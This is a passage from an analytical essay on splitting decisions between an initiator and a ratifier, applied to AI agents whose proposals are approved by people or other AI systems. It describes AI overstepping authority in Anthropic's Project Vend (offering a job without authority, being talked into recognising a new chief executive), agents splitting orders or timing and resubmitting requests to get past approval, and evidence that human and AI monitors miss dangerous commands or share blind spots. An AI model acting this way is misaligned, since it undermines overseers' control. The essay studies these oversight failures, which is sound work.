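probability that both accept = ρp + (1 − ρ)p² = p² + ρp(1 − p)

ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two decisions, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. In the example p is 0.2 for a bad project, so with ρ = 0.5 the initiator and ratifier both accept it with probability 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. Twelve bad projects pass, compared with four if the decisions are independent. With ρ = 1, all 20 bad projects that the initiator proposed pass, and the ratifier carries out 875 reviews without changing any outcome.

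Correlation also saves some good projects, since a ratifier who shares the initiator's judgement refuses fewer of them. If ρ is 0.5 for good projects too, she refuses 21 instead of 43. She disagrees with the initiator half as often about both good and bad projects, but her reviews cost as much as before. For ratification to be worthwhile, a bad project must now cost more than (21.4 + 43.75) ÷ 8, or about 8.1. At ρ = 0.9 the threshold would be about 30. If reviews were free, it would stay at 2.7 for any ρ below 1, because correlation would reduce the number of bad projects she stops and the number of good ones she refuses by the same proportion.

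That proportion no longer holds if the two share their mistakes more often on one kind of project. Li and Hai (2026) extended the Sah–Stiglitz model to allow for this in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They found considerable error correlation even between different AI models, though they measured it on a scale that cannot be read directly as ρ. Suppose a well-presented fraud deceives both the bed company's screeners, while their doubts about good projects are unrelated. With ρ = 0.5 for bad projects and 0 for good ones, the ratifier refuses all 43 good projects but stops only 8 bad ones, and the break-even cost rises to about 10.8.

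Correlation between the two judgements also makes two approvals less informative. When only the initiator approves, about 2.3% of accepted projects are bad. A second approval reduces this to 0.5% if the judgements are independent, but only to 1.4% if ρ = 0.5. A shareholder who sees two signatures and assumes independence will therefore underestimate the risk of a bad project by a factor of almost three.

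Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear plants have used the same arithmetic since 1983. Their Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) estimates how likely an action is to fail if the one before it failed. It sets the degree of dependence at 5% for "low", about 14% for "moderate" and 50% for "high". If we use these as values of ρ, about 5, 6 and 12 bad projects, respectively, pass both of the bed company's screeners. Yang and Park (2026) pointed out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that nobody documented a technical basis for the percentages. The method's handbook recommended revising them as data became available, but engineers still use the originals.

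Yang and Park made a preliminary attempt to find better values by recording students' errors on a simulated nuclear plant. For eight pairs of actions, they estimated degrees of dependence from 20% to 100%. Each estimate rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed, and the same student performed both, so the results are weak evidence of how a second person would do. They still give some reason to doubt that one standard percentage would suit every pair of decisions.

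### Copying the first judgement

The ratifier may also agree with the initiator because she copies the initiator's decision. *Recursive Organization Improvement* gives copying a separate probability, which has the same effect on the numbers as ρ. If the ratifier copies half the time and otherwise judges independently, 12 bad projects pass, as when ρ is 0.5. If she copies half the time and also shares the initiator's judgement in half of the remaining cases, 16 pass.

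Copying is easier to prevent than a shared blind spot, since the company can hide the initiator's recommendation until the ratifier has reached her own view. Getting people to work this way is difficult. Hospitals often require two nurses to check a dose, and *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations in which nurses performed more than 90% of the required double-checks but only about 1% were fully independent. In most of the checks, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

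Other hospital evidence is mixed. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* associated double-checking with a 30% lower risk of omitted doses, although the double-checked prescriptions may have differed from the rest in other ways. The paper also cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the comparative studies in that review had not defined independent checking or examined whether nurses did it. They are therefore weak evidence about the effect of an independent second judgement, but they do give reason to suspect that a rule requiring two signatures may not reduce errors in practice.

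The initiator may also relax her standards because somebody else will check her work. When Sah and Stiglitz let screeners choose their own standards, those in series chose laxer ones than those in parallel. Some laxity is sensible, because nobody reconsiders a good project that the initiator drops. But if she stops judging and forwards all 1,000 projects, the ratifier becomes the only screener and passes 855 good projects and 20 bad ones. The company then pays for 1,000 reviews to get the same result it had with the initiator alone.

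### Independence of error and independence of interest

Two judgements are independent in error if one person's mistake does not make the other's more likely. They are independent in interest if the ratifier would not gain from what tempts the initiator. Sah and Stiglitz's model covers only independence of error. In their 1988 article, they assumed that everyone in the organisation has the same objectives and differs only in judgement, and in their earlier article they deliberately set incentives aside.

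Fama and Jensen were mainly concerned with independence of interest, which can exist without independence of judgement, and vice versa. The sisters who own the bed workshop have the same interest in its profits, but one may still ask the other to look over an expensive purchase because she may notice something different. Conversely, a finance manager may have no stake in the buyer's schemes but still share all her mistaken beliefs about castors.

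Conflicts of interest also affect how much a ratifier is worth. Suppose that suppliers bribe the buyer to propose all 100 bad projects, while she still proposes 855 good ones. An honest ratifier who accepts 20% of bad projects stops 80 of them, and she is worth her cost if a bad project loses more than about 1.1. The threshold was 5.4 in the original example, where the initiator was honest but fallible. A model that covers only error can therefore greatly understate the value of a ratifier with separate interests.

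It can also overstate what a ratifier achieves. A dishonest buyer can learn which bad proposals the ratifier tends to miss and submit those, or leave out the facts that would expose them. If this raises the ratifier's acceptance rate for bad projects from 20% to 40%, 40 of the 100 bad projects pass instead of 20. If the suppliers bribe the ratifier as well, all 100 pass, however much the buyer's and ratifier's judgements would otherwise have differed.

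Shared mistakes and bribery also need different remedies. A finance manager whose training and sources of information differ from the buyer's is less likely to repeat the buyer's mistakes, but suppliers can still bribe her. Rewarding her for how well she checks, as Fama and Jensen's hierarchy requires, gives her a reason to resist a bribe but does not help her see a flaw that she and the buyer both overlook.

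## Initiation by AI systems and ratification by people

A ratifier can only approve or refuse the proposals she receives, so the initiator influences the outcome even when the ratifier is honest, attentive and well informed. If a company has AI agents initiate decisions and people ratify them, its control depends on how strong this influence is and how well people judge proposals as the number of proposals grows.

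### The advantage of making the only proposal

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed the initiator's advantage in votes on local budgets. In their model, an official such as a school superintendent proposes a budget. Voters can accept it or revert to an amount already set by law, but they cannot propose a budget of their own. They assumed that the official wants the largest budget the voters will pass.

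Suppose the bed company's finance manager has to decide how much to spend on a stock-control system. In units of £10,000, her ideal is 4, and if she refuses the proposal the company will spend 0. If she dislikes overspending exactly as much as underspending, 8 is as bad for her as 0, so she will accept anything up to 8. A proposer who wants to spend 10 will therefore offer 8. She approves it, although it leaves her no better off than having no system at all. (Romer and Rosenthal assumed that an indifferent voter votes yes.) When the fallback is below her ideal:

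highest amount she accepts = 2 × her ideal − fallback

If the company would otherwise spend 2 on keeping its old system, the limit falls from 8 to 6. If it would otherwise spend 4, she accepts nothing above 4. These figures depend on the symmetry in the example. Romer and Rosenthal proved more generally that when the fallback is already below the middle voter's ideal, lowering it further never reduces what the proposer can get and may increase it.

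An AI agent can have the same effect as the official who wants a bigger budget, even if it has no desire for money. If the company instructs its purchasing agent to prevent shortages and says little about cost, the agent will tend to order too much. The finance manager will still approve the orders if refusing them would leave the assembly line without castors. Romer and Rosenthal also assumed that the proposer cannot change the fallback, but inside a company it often can. An agent that submits its request the day before the castors run out makes refusal much more damaging than it would have been a month earlier.

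A proposer can also try again after a rejection. In *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, Romer and Rosenthal (1979) extended their analysis to a series of elections. A school board has to wait for the next vote, while an AI agent can rewrite a rejected proposal and resubmit it within seconds. If the finance manager rejects a bad proposal nine times out of ten and judges each version independently, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of ten versions will be approved.

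Cheap proposals are also less informative. Lupia (1992) studied voters who know less about a proposal than about the status quo and are unsure what the proposer wants, in a setting where getting a proposal onto the ballot costs money. This cost gives voters a clue, since someone who spends £5,000 on a proposal presumably expects to gain more than that. When an AI agent can draft a business case for a few pence, the finance manager loses this clue.

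### Formal and real authority

A person who ratifies an AI agent's proposals often doesn't know exactly what they are approving, unlike the voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. If a board always approves the chief executive's recommendations, the board has formal authority but the chief executive has real authority.

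In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out what a set of possible projects is worth. In the terms used here, the superior is the ratifier and the subordinate is the proposer. The ratifier succeeds with probability E, and the proposer succeeds with probability e. If the ratifier is informed, she chooses the project she likes best, whatever the proposer recommends. If only the proposer is informed, she approves his recommendation, because she expects it to be better than nothing and a blind choice of her own could be disastrous. If neither is informed, nothing goes ahead. The proposer therefore decides in effect with probability:

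(1 − E) × e

With e = 0.9, this is 0.36 if E = 0.6 and about 0.86 if E = 0.05. The ratifier has the same formal authority in both cases.

Approving without knowing can be sensible, and how much it costs depends on how well the two parties' preferences match. Let α be the average value to the ratifier of the proposer's favourite project, as a fraction of the value of her own favourite. Leaving aside the cost of her time, she can expect this fraction of the best possible result:

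E + (1 − E) × e × α

When E falls from 0.6 to 0.05, her result drops from 92% of the best possible to 82% if α is 0.9, and from 71% to 31% if α is 0.3. An inattentive ratifier therefore loses little if the AI agent's proposals suit the company well. But Aghion and Tirole assumed that the proposer's favourite project never leaves the ratifier worse off than doing nothing. That assumption fails for an agent that might propose deleting the customer database, so approving its proposals unread is more dangerous.

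### Why more proposals mean less knowledge of each

Aghion and Tirole also considered a superior with several subordinates, where effort spent on one makes it harder to attend to the others. Suppose the finance manager has 24 hours a week for proposals, and E, her chance of being informed about a proposal, is proportional to the time she spends on it and is 0.6 at two hours. If people send her 12 proposals a week, she has two hours for each, and E is 0.6. If AI agents send her 144, she has ten minutes for each, and E is 0.05.

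E can fall even if the number of proposals stays the same. In the model, the ratifier's benefit from a little more checking is proportional to 1 − αe, because checking helps only to the extent that the proposer would otherwise get it wrong. If α is 0.8 and the proposer's e rises from 0.5 to 0.9, this benefit falls from 0.6 to 0.28. A more capable AI agent therefore gains real authority both because it knows more and because the ratifier has less reason to check.

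Aghion and Tirole found that a superior investigates less when a decision is more urgent. Two days of review add little to the three weeks a person might take to prepare a proposal, but they account for almost all the delay when an AI agent prepares one in four minutes.

In their model, subordinates put more effort into finding good projects when they expect an overloaded manager to overrule them less often, so the best-run organisation keeps its managers somewhat overloaded. This benefit is unlikely to carry over to AI agents. An AI purchasing agent does not become discouraged when the finance manager refuses ten requests in a row, so a company that overloads its managers loses control without gaining initiative.

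Besides lacking time, the ratifier may lose the knowledge she needs. The finance manager could ask the bed company's buyer about the castors, but once a purchasing agent has replaced the buyer, there may be nobody to ask. Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, suggested that companies should occasionally hand tasks back to people to preserve their skills, even tasks that AI could do entirely. Their position paper does not test how often this would be necessary.

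### Review load at a software company

Software companies are a good place to look for overloaded ratifiers because they record who proposed and who approved each code change. A programmer normally submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the shared code.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a medium-sized company that let its programmers use AI coding tools without a budget limit. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from a panel of 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. They estimated the tools' effect on output by comparing how each developer's output changed after adoption with how it changed among colleagues whose use stayed the same. Their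 main figures on review describe trends across the whole company, with no second company for comparison.

By the end, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and it labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. Only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer handled about twice as many as before.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
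| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

On these figures, people commented on roughly 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, but this was a smaller share of a much larger total. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while that reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61. A careful reviewer who finds no fault may approve without commenting, but if the additional approvals had been as careful as the earlier reviews, one would expect comments to have grown in proportion.

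Queues also grew. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human review took at least 63 hours to complete. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company reduced overall delays mainly by sending fewer changes through this kind of review.

Reviewers do not seem to have been especially lenient towards AI. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. People were about as likely to review an AI-authored pull request as any other, wrote about 9% more comments on it and took about 20% longer between the first review and the final decision. This suggests that reviews became sparser more because of the number of proposals than because of any special trust in AI.

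Evidence from public code is less consistent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those that did. Weighting by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", presumably people running many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before any detectable AI use, so the agents cannot explain all of the difference.

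*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. AI-assisted pull requests from contributors with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The pattern was reversed for pull requests that people wrote without AI. AI use seems to have been associated with more lenient treatment, although the contributors may have chosen easier tasks.

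### Approving an agent's actions one by one

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, has published figures on much smaller decisions. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user's permission before running a command or changing a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. But when the agent presented a plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time.

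To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the research company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated check based on an AI model blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

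The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check had let through. Blocking every command that either the testers or the check refused would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so human approval would have added less than one percentage point to the automated check alone.

Anthropic ran this study to support a change to its own product, and the testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own files. People guarding a real database would probably catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. The testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain this drop, but unless the research company chose the moment of each test at random, it could also mean that the testers who reached 50 requests were faster clickers to begin with.

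On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The check blocks actions it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The agent then looks for another way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to ordinary approval requests. This limit also addresses the problem of an agent that keeps resubmitting refused proposals. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

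Many users had already been moving away from step-by-step approval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose with experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, though The Decoder describes the difference as small. Experienced users therefore ratify less beforehand and intervene more during implementation, when some damage may already have been done.

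### What a high approval rate can mean

Anthropic took the 97% as a sign that many users were approving requests by reflex. But most commands a coding agent runs are harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. The table shows two invented companies whose ratifiers each receive 1,000 proposals and never refuse a good one.

| | Good agent, careful ratifier | Poor agent, careless ratifier |
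|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals | 30 | 150 |
| Bad proposals refused | 30 | 30 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Bad proposals approved | 0 | 120 |

The approval rate cannot distinguish these companies, and it also does not reflect the proposer's advantage in Romer and Rosenthal's model. A proposer who knows exactly what the finance manager will accept offers 8 every time and gets 100% approval, while the manager gains nothing from any of the decisions. Aghion and Tirole similarly warned about measuring real authority by how often superiors overrule their subordinates. A subordinate who expects a refusal may never make the proposal, so a superior with a great deal of influence may rarely overrule anyone.

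The best evidence for the favourable reading comes from after the changes went live at He and colleagues' company. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, even as human review became thinner. Developers were also not disproportionately likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix. Within seven days, AI-authored changes had more follow-up fixes than other changes, but also more follow-up features, and the two increases differed by only 0.3 percentage points, which is well within chance.

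These results make it hard to argue that reduced human review caused an immediate collapse in quality, but they don't establish that people were still exercising control. The AI reviewers, which had come to cover 84% of pull requests, may have caught the faults instead. Other faults may not have led to reversals yet because nobody has noticed them. He and colleagues acknowledged that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Averages are also insensitive to rare disasters, so the reversal rate would barely rise if one change in 50,000 exposed every customer's data.

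A company could tell which of the two readings is right by having someone with plenty of time re-examine a random sample of approved proposals, without telling them which ones raised doubts the first time. In the example, a sample of 200 would contain no bad proposals at the first company and about 25 at the second. The company could also give the same ratifiers ten proposals on some days and fifty on others, chosen at random, with known faults among them. If they catch as many of the faults on the busy days as on the quiet ones, overload is not the problem. To learn whether human review still matters, the company could randomly assign some changes to careful review and compare serious incidents over the following year.

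Anthropic's experiment comes closest to such a test, and it supports the pessimistic reading for routine permission requests. Users' rejection of 39% of plans suggests the opposite for larger decisions. People seem more willing to exercise judgement when they receive few proposals and can understand them, although rejecting a plan may often just mean asking for a revision.

### Remedies and their costs

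The finance manager could ratify only proposals above a threshold. If she sees only the 12 largest of the 144 weekly proposals, she can again spend two hours on each, and E returns to 0.6. If those 12 account for 80% of the money, she is informed about 48% of spending instead of 5%, but the other 132 proposals go ahead without prior review. An agent could also split a £14,000 order into fifteen orders below a £1,000 threshold, so the company also needs a cumulative limit and someone to maintain it.

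In Romer and Rosenthal's model, letting the proposer spend a little without approval has a less obvious benefit. If the purchasing agent may spend £20,000 on the stock-control system by itself, refusing its proposal leaves the company with a modest system instead of none, so the most the finance manager would accept falls from £80,000 to £60,000. Their example was Oregon, where school districts could by law raise a certain amount and needed voters' approval only to raise more.

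It may be better to base a threshold on how hard an action is to undo than on its price. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, graded what agents can do partly in this way. A £200 payment to a stranger may therefore deserve more attention than a £5,000 draft order that anyone can cancel. The company can also have the agent save its work as a draft or pending record, which a person can correct before it takes effect, though this adds some delay. Another option is to let the agent decide when to ask. This suits cases that nobody can specify in advance, but it depends on the agent recognising when it needs help, and Safin and Balta warned that requests that are too frequent or too vague erode users' trust.

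Approving rules in advance lets a ratifier spend time on one rule instead of on each order. The finance manager might spend two days on a rule that lets the purchasing agent buy up to 2,500 castors a month from three named suppliers at no more than £8 each. She can study the rule far more closely than she could each order. But she has approved orders whose circumstances she does not know, and until somebody changes the rule, it will keep allowing purchases from a supplier whose castors have started to crack. If the agent drafts the rule, it also regains the proposer's advantage, now over hundreds of purchases at once.

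People also write rules that are far too broad. Anthropic reported that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let certain commands run without their approval. It counted 5% who allowed any command and another 43% who allowed any program in a general-purpose language such as Python, which is much the same in practice. These users avoided interruptions by giving up nearly all control.

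Even a well-written rule needs interpretation. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of its automated check on 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions, the check missed 17% of them. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic acknowledged that the automated check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

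None of this helps a finance manager whose ideal is 4 when the proposer offers 8. She needs alternatives. If a second proposer offers 5, she will choose it over 8, and further competition should push the offers towards 4. Having to choose also prevents her from clicking "approve" out of habit. But if the same agent draws up the whole list, it can offer her 8, 9 and 10. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reports that, in some circumstances, controlling the agenda alone appears to be enough to control a group's decision. At least one option should therefore come from a different source, such as a person or an agent with different instructions. Alternatives also take time to read. With three options for each of 12 proposals, the finance manager has 40 minutes per option, and her chance of being informed about each falls from 0.6 to 0.2, so alternatives are worth requiring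 mainly for a few large decisions.

To measure whether the ratifier is paying attention, the company occasionally plants a proposal with a known fault and records whether she refuses it. If she knows about these tests, she also has a reason to keep reading when real faults are rare. Somebody has to write realistic faults and make sure that nobody carries out the faulty proposals, as the research company did in Anthropic's experiment by changing only the text on the screen. The results also come slowly. At two planted cases a week, collecting 20 takes ten weeks, and if she catches ten of them, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Planted faults also cannot reveal whether she would knowingly accept an overpriced proposal, because approving 8 is not a mistake when the only alternative is 0.

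## Ratification by one AI system of another's proposals

A company whose managers cannot keep up with its AI agents' proposals may use a second AI system to approve them. An approving agent can read all 144 of the bed company's weekly proposals for a few pounds, and it need not become less accurate as it works through them. In Anthropic's study of permission requests, an automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than the human testers did, but those commands were clearly dangerous. Deciding whether a customer deserves a refund takes judgement, and a second AI system may make the same judgement as the first.

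### A shopkeeper and its chief executive

Anthropic tried this arrangement in a small shop in its San Francisco office, with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by having them run real businesses. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first phase, in which a single agent, a version of Claude called Claudius, ran the shop and sold to Anthropic staff. The shop lost money. Claudius handed out discounts and free items, and staff goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

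For the second phase, Anthropic added an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sale at a loss, and Claudius had to report back in a chat channel for the two agents. One of Cash's messages announced that "All financial decisions require CEO approval" and banned prices with a margin below 50%. Claudius therefore held decision management, while Cash ratified its decisions and did at least the measuring part of monitoring. (Cash did not measure very well. The same message understated the revenue still needed to reach the quarterly target by about $64, going by its own figures.)

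The arrangement tested AI ratification only on the selling side, where Cash's approval mattered for discounts, gifts and refunds. Claudius had no access to a payment system, because Anthropic wanted it to check with a person before every purchase, so the agents could not place an order like the one for 2,000 castors on their own.

After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers but granted about eight times as many, an approval rate of roughly 89%. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Anthropic pointed out that the shop gives up all the revenue with either.

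These percentages do not settle whether Cash saved the shop money. Let D, F, R and K be the amounts the shop used to lose each month through discounts, free items, refunds and store credits. If the average size of each stayed the same, then:

monthly saving = 0.8D + 0.5F − 2R − K

If the shop had been losing $500 a month through discounts, $200 through free items, and $50 each through refunds and credits, it would save $350 a month. If refunds and credits had instead cost $200 each, it would lose another $100 a month. Some refunds must also have been fair, and their number would grow with sales under any chief executive. Anthropic itself thought the shop may have started to make money in spite of Cash.

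The previous section's caution that a high approval rate may only mean most proposals are good applies less strongly here. Each request was for the shop to give up money, and Anthropic had installed Cash partly to stop Claudius from doing so indiscriminately. Cash's announced rule covered prices, but a customer who can't get a discount may be just as happy with a store credit.

### What the chief executive missed

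Anthropic attributed this to Cash sharing many of Claudius's deficiencies and blind spots, as one would expect of two agents running on the same underlying model. In one case, an engineer asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed now. Cash called the idea "Brilliant!" and proposed terms for 400 pounds of onions at $0.65 a pound, and Claudius did not object. Cash cancelled the plan after another staff member told them that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law, bans such contracts. Many human chief executives would not have known this either, but the staff member helped by supplying knowledge that neither agent had applied.

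Nothing suggests that Cash was generous with refunds because it misunderstood what they cost. Anthropic suspected that training its models to be helpful led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, Cash and Claudius shared a disposition as well as some gaps in knowledge. Their chat channel did not help, and staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two agents had spent the night congratulating each other on "eternal transcendence".

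The separation also depended on Claudius to submit its decisions. When a member of staff reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Claudius mentioned that the offer would need Cash's approval only after somebody else objected that it had no authority to employ people. During a vote on the chief executive's name, staff convinced Claudius that they had elected a colleague called Mihir to the job, and the people running the experiment had to reinstate Cash. A proposer that can be persuaded to recognise a new ratifier needs permissions and credentials that do not depend on its own opinion.

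Two other changes helped more than Cash did. One was a procedure that required Claudius to research prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. Its prices went up and its promised waits got longer, but both became more realistic. The procedure, which Anthropic imposed, resembles the rules that a finance manager approves in advance, except that it told Claudius how to prepare a decision without dictating the outcome.

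Anthropic also added Clothius, an agent that designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other merchandise. Many of its products made a decent profit, which Anthropic partly credited to the clear separation of roles between Clothius and Claudius, since Claudius could concentrate on food and drinks. The two agents divided labour within decision management, as when one person at the bed company orders the castors and another pays for them. Neither agent ratified or monitored the other's decisions, so Clothius's success is not evidence for separating decision management from decision control.

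Cash's failure is not strong evidence against this kind of ratification either, because Project Vend was not a controlled comparison. Between the phases, Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It also gave Claudius customer records, a web browser, reminders and a way to collect payment before ordering, and opened machines in New York and London. Anthropic acknowledged no clean boundary between the phases. Discounts could have fallen without Cash because Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock, its instructions improved, and the staff grew tired of haggling.

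The shared-model explanation is plausible but untested. Anthropic fixed some of Cash's faults with more forceful instructions, which suggests that the model was not the whole problem. Researchers could test the explanation better by running several similar shops and randomly assigning each one no chief executive, one on the same model as the shopkeeper, or one on a different model. They could then give all the chief executives the same requests and compare which ones they refused.

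### Who approved what in a later shop

Andon Labs later opened larger businesses, including Andon Market, a San Francisco store that an AI agent called Luna has run since April 2026. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a lead agent that acts as chief executive over other agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics, with no human decision-makers. However, Moneywise reports that Andon Labs' own operations team still approves significant purchases, so the arrangement may not simply be a larger version of Cash and Claudius. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post in Luna's name, claims that no person approved certain orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards beforehand. This is weak evidence because the claim comes from the agent itself, and it doesn't show whether any other agent could have refused the orders.

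The clearest record of approvals concerns the dismissal of an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs asked Luna to look up the policy and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

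People therefore ratified and implemented the decision, and they helped initiate it, since their question hinted at the answer. Their review may have been narrow. According to The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, co-founder Lukas Petersson said the company would intervene if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. Full ratification would also require judging whether dismissal was the best choice for the shop. On this evidence, Andon Market is a case of AI management with human control, at least for its more important decisions, and it does not show how well one AI system ratifies another's proposals.

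Luna's case suggests that the leniency in Project Vend was not limited to older models. Luna ran on a later version of Claude, and its balance fell from $100,000 to $61,200. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that Petersson blamed the losses on Luna's overly lenient management. If he is right, a second copy of Luna would have been a poor choice to ratify its proposals.

### How often models share their mistakes

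Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same errors, comparing more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants' CVs. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time.

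This 60% covers only cases where both models go wrong. It leaves out how often that happens, so it is not a value for ρ, the correlation used earlier to work out how many bad projects pass two screeners. The 60% matters most when a company asks two agents to choose separately and treats any disagreement as a warning. Suppose the bed company's purchasing agent and approving agent each choose one of four castor suppliers, only one of which is good. When both choose badly, they would disagree two times in three if their mistakes were unrelated. With 60% agreement, they disagree only two times in five, and in the other three the company takes a shared mistake for confirmation.

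Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors. The larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers. A company therefore can't assume that buying its approving agent from another supplier makes the second judgement independent. Faulty questions could explain part of this correlation, since good models will agree with one another and be marked wrong wherever the official answer is mistaken. But faulty questions would not explain why models from the same developer share more errors.

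Measuring similarity between accurate models is harder than it looks, because they agree mostly by being right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure of the form:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

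Expected agreement is what the two models' accuracy alone would produce. The measure is 0 if they agree no more than that and 1 if they always agree. The full version also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each answer. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. They also had models grade one another's answers, and the graders favoured models similar to themselves, even after controlling for those models' accuracy.

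Models may favour their own work most of all. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reports that GPT-4 and Llama 2 recognised their own summaries of news articles more often than chance and tended to rate them higher than those written by others. Training models to recognise their own text better strengthened this preference. Removing the proposer's name from a request may therefore do little to make the approving agent impartial.

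A model may prefer its own answer because the answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, where answers can be checked. Much of the stronger models' preference for their own answers was justified. But when a stronger model had answered wrongly, it was more likely than a weaker one to prefer its own wrong answer. Having the model reason at length before judging reduced this bias. The bias makes the overall finding less reassuring for a company, because a ratifier can prevent a loss only when the proposal is bad.

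These experiments used models that developers have since replaced, and most of the tasks were exam questions rather than business decisions, so the bed company can't use the results to predict how many bad orders its approving agent will pass. The company could find out by giving both agents a few hundred old orders with known outcomes and counting how often the approving agent accepts the purchasing agent's mistakes.

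### Agreement with a bribe and without one

Economists have mostly worried about a different reason for a supervisor to approve too much, which is bribery. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), Jean Tirole modelled an organisation with a principal, a supervisor and an agent who can bribe the supervisor. The agent knows how favourable the conditions for his work are, but the principal does not. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of the conditions and sometimes learns nothing. She can hide proof but cannot forge it.

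In the bed company, the shareholders are the principal, the finance manager is the supervisor and the human buyer is the agent. Suppose that castors cost £6 in some months and £7 in others, and only the buyer knows which. Without proof, the company has to allow him £7 for each of 2,000 castors, or it may run out. In a cheap month he can then keep £2,000, perhaps by splitting it with the supplier. If the finance manager finds proof that the price is £6, he loses this money, so he will pay her anything up to £2,000 to stay silent. She will report what she found only if:

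her reward for reporting ≥ the buyer's gain from her silence

A reward of £2,000 costs the company everything the report saves, but the company can take most of it back by lowering her fixed salary. If she finds proof for one order in four, she earns an average of £500 per order in rewards and will accept a salary lower by nearly that amount. The difference compensates her for an uncertain income. In Tirole's model, the possibility of bribery therefore costs the principal money even though nobody pays a bribe under the best contract.

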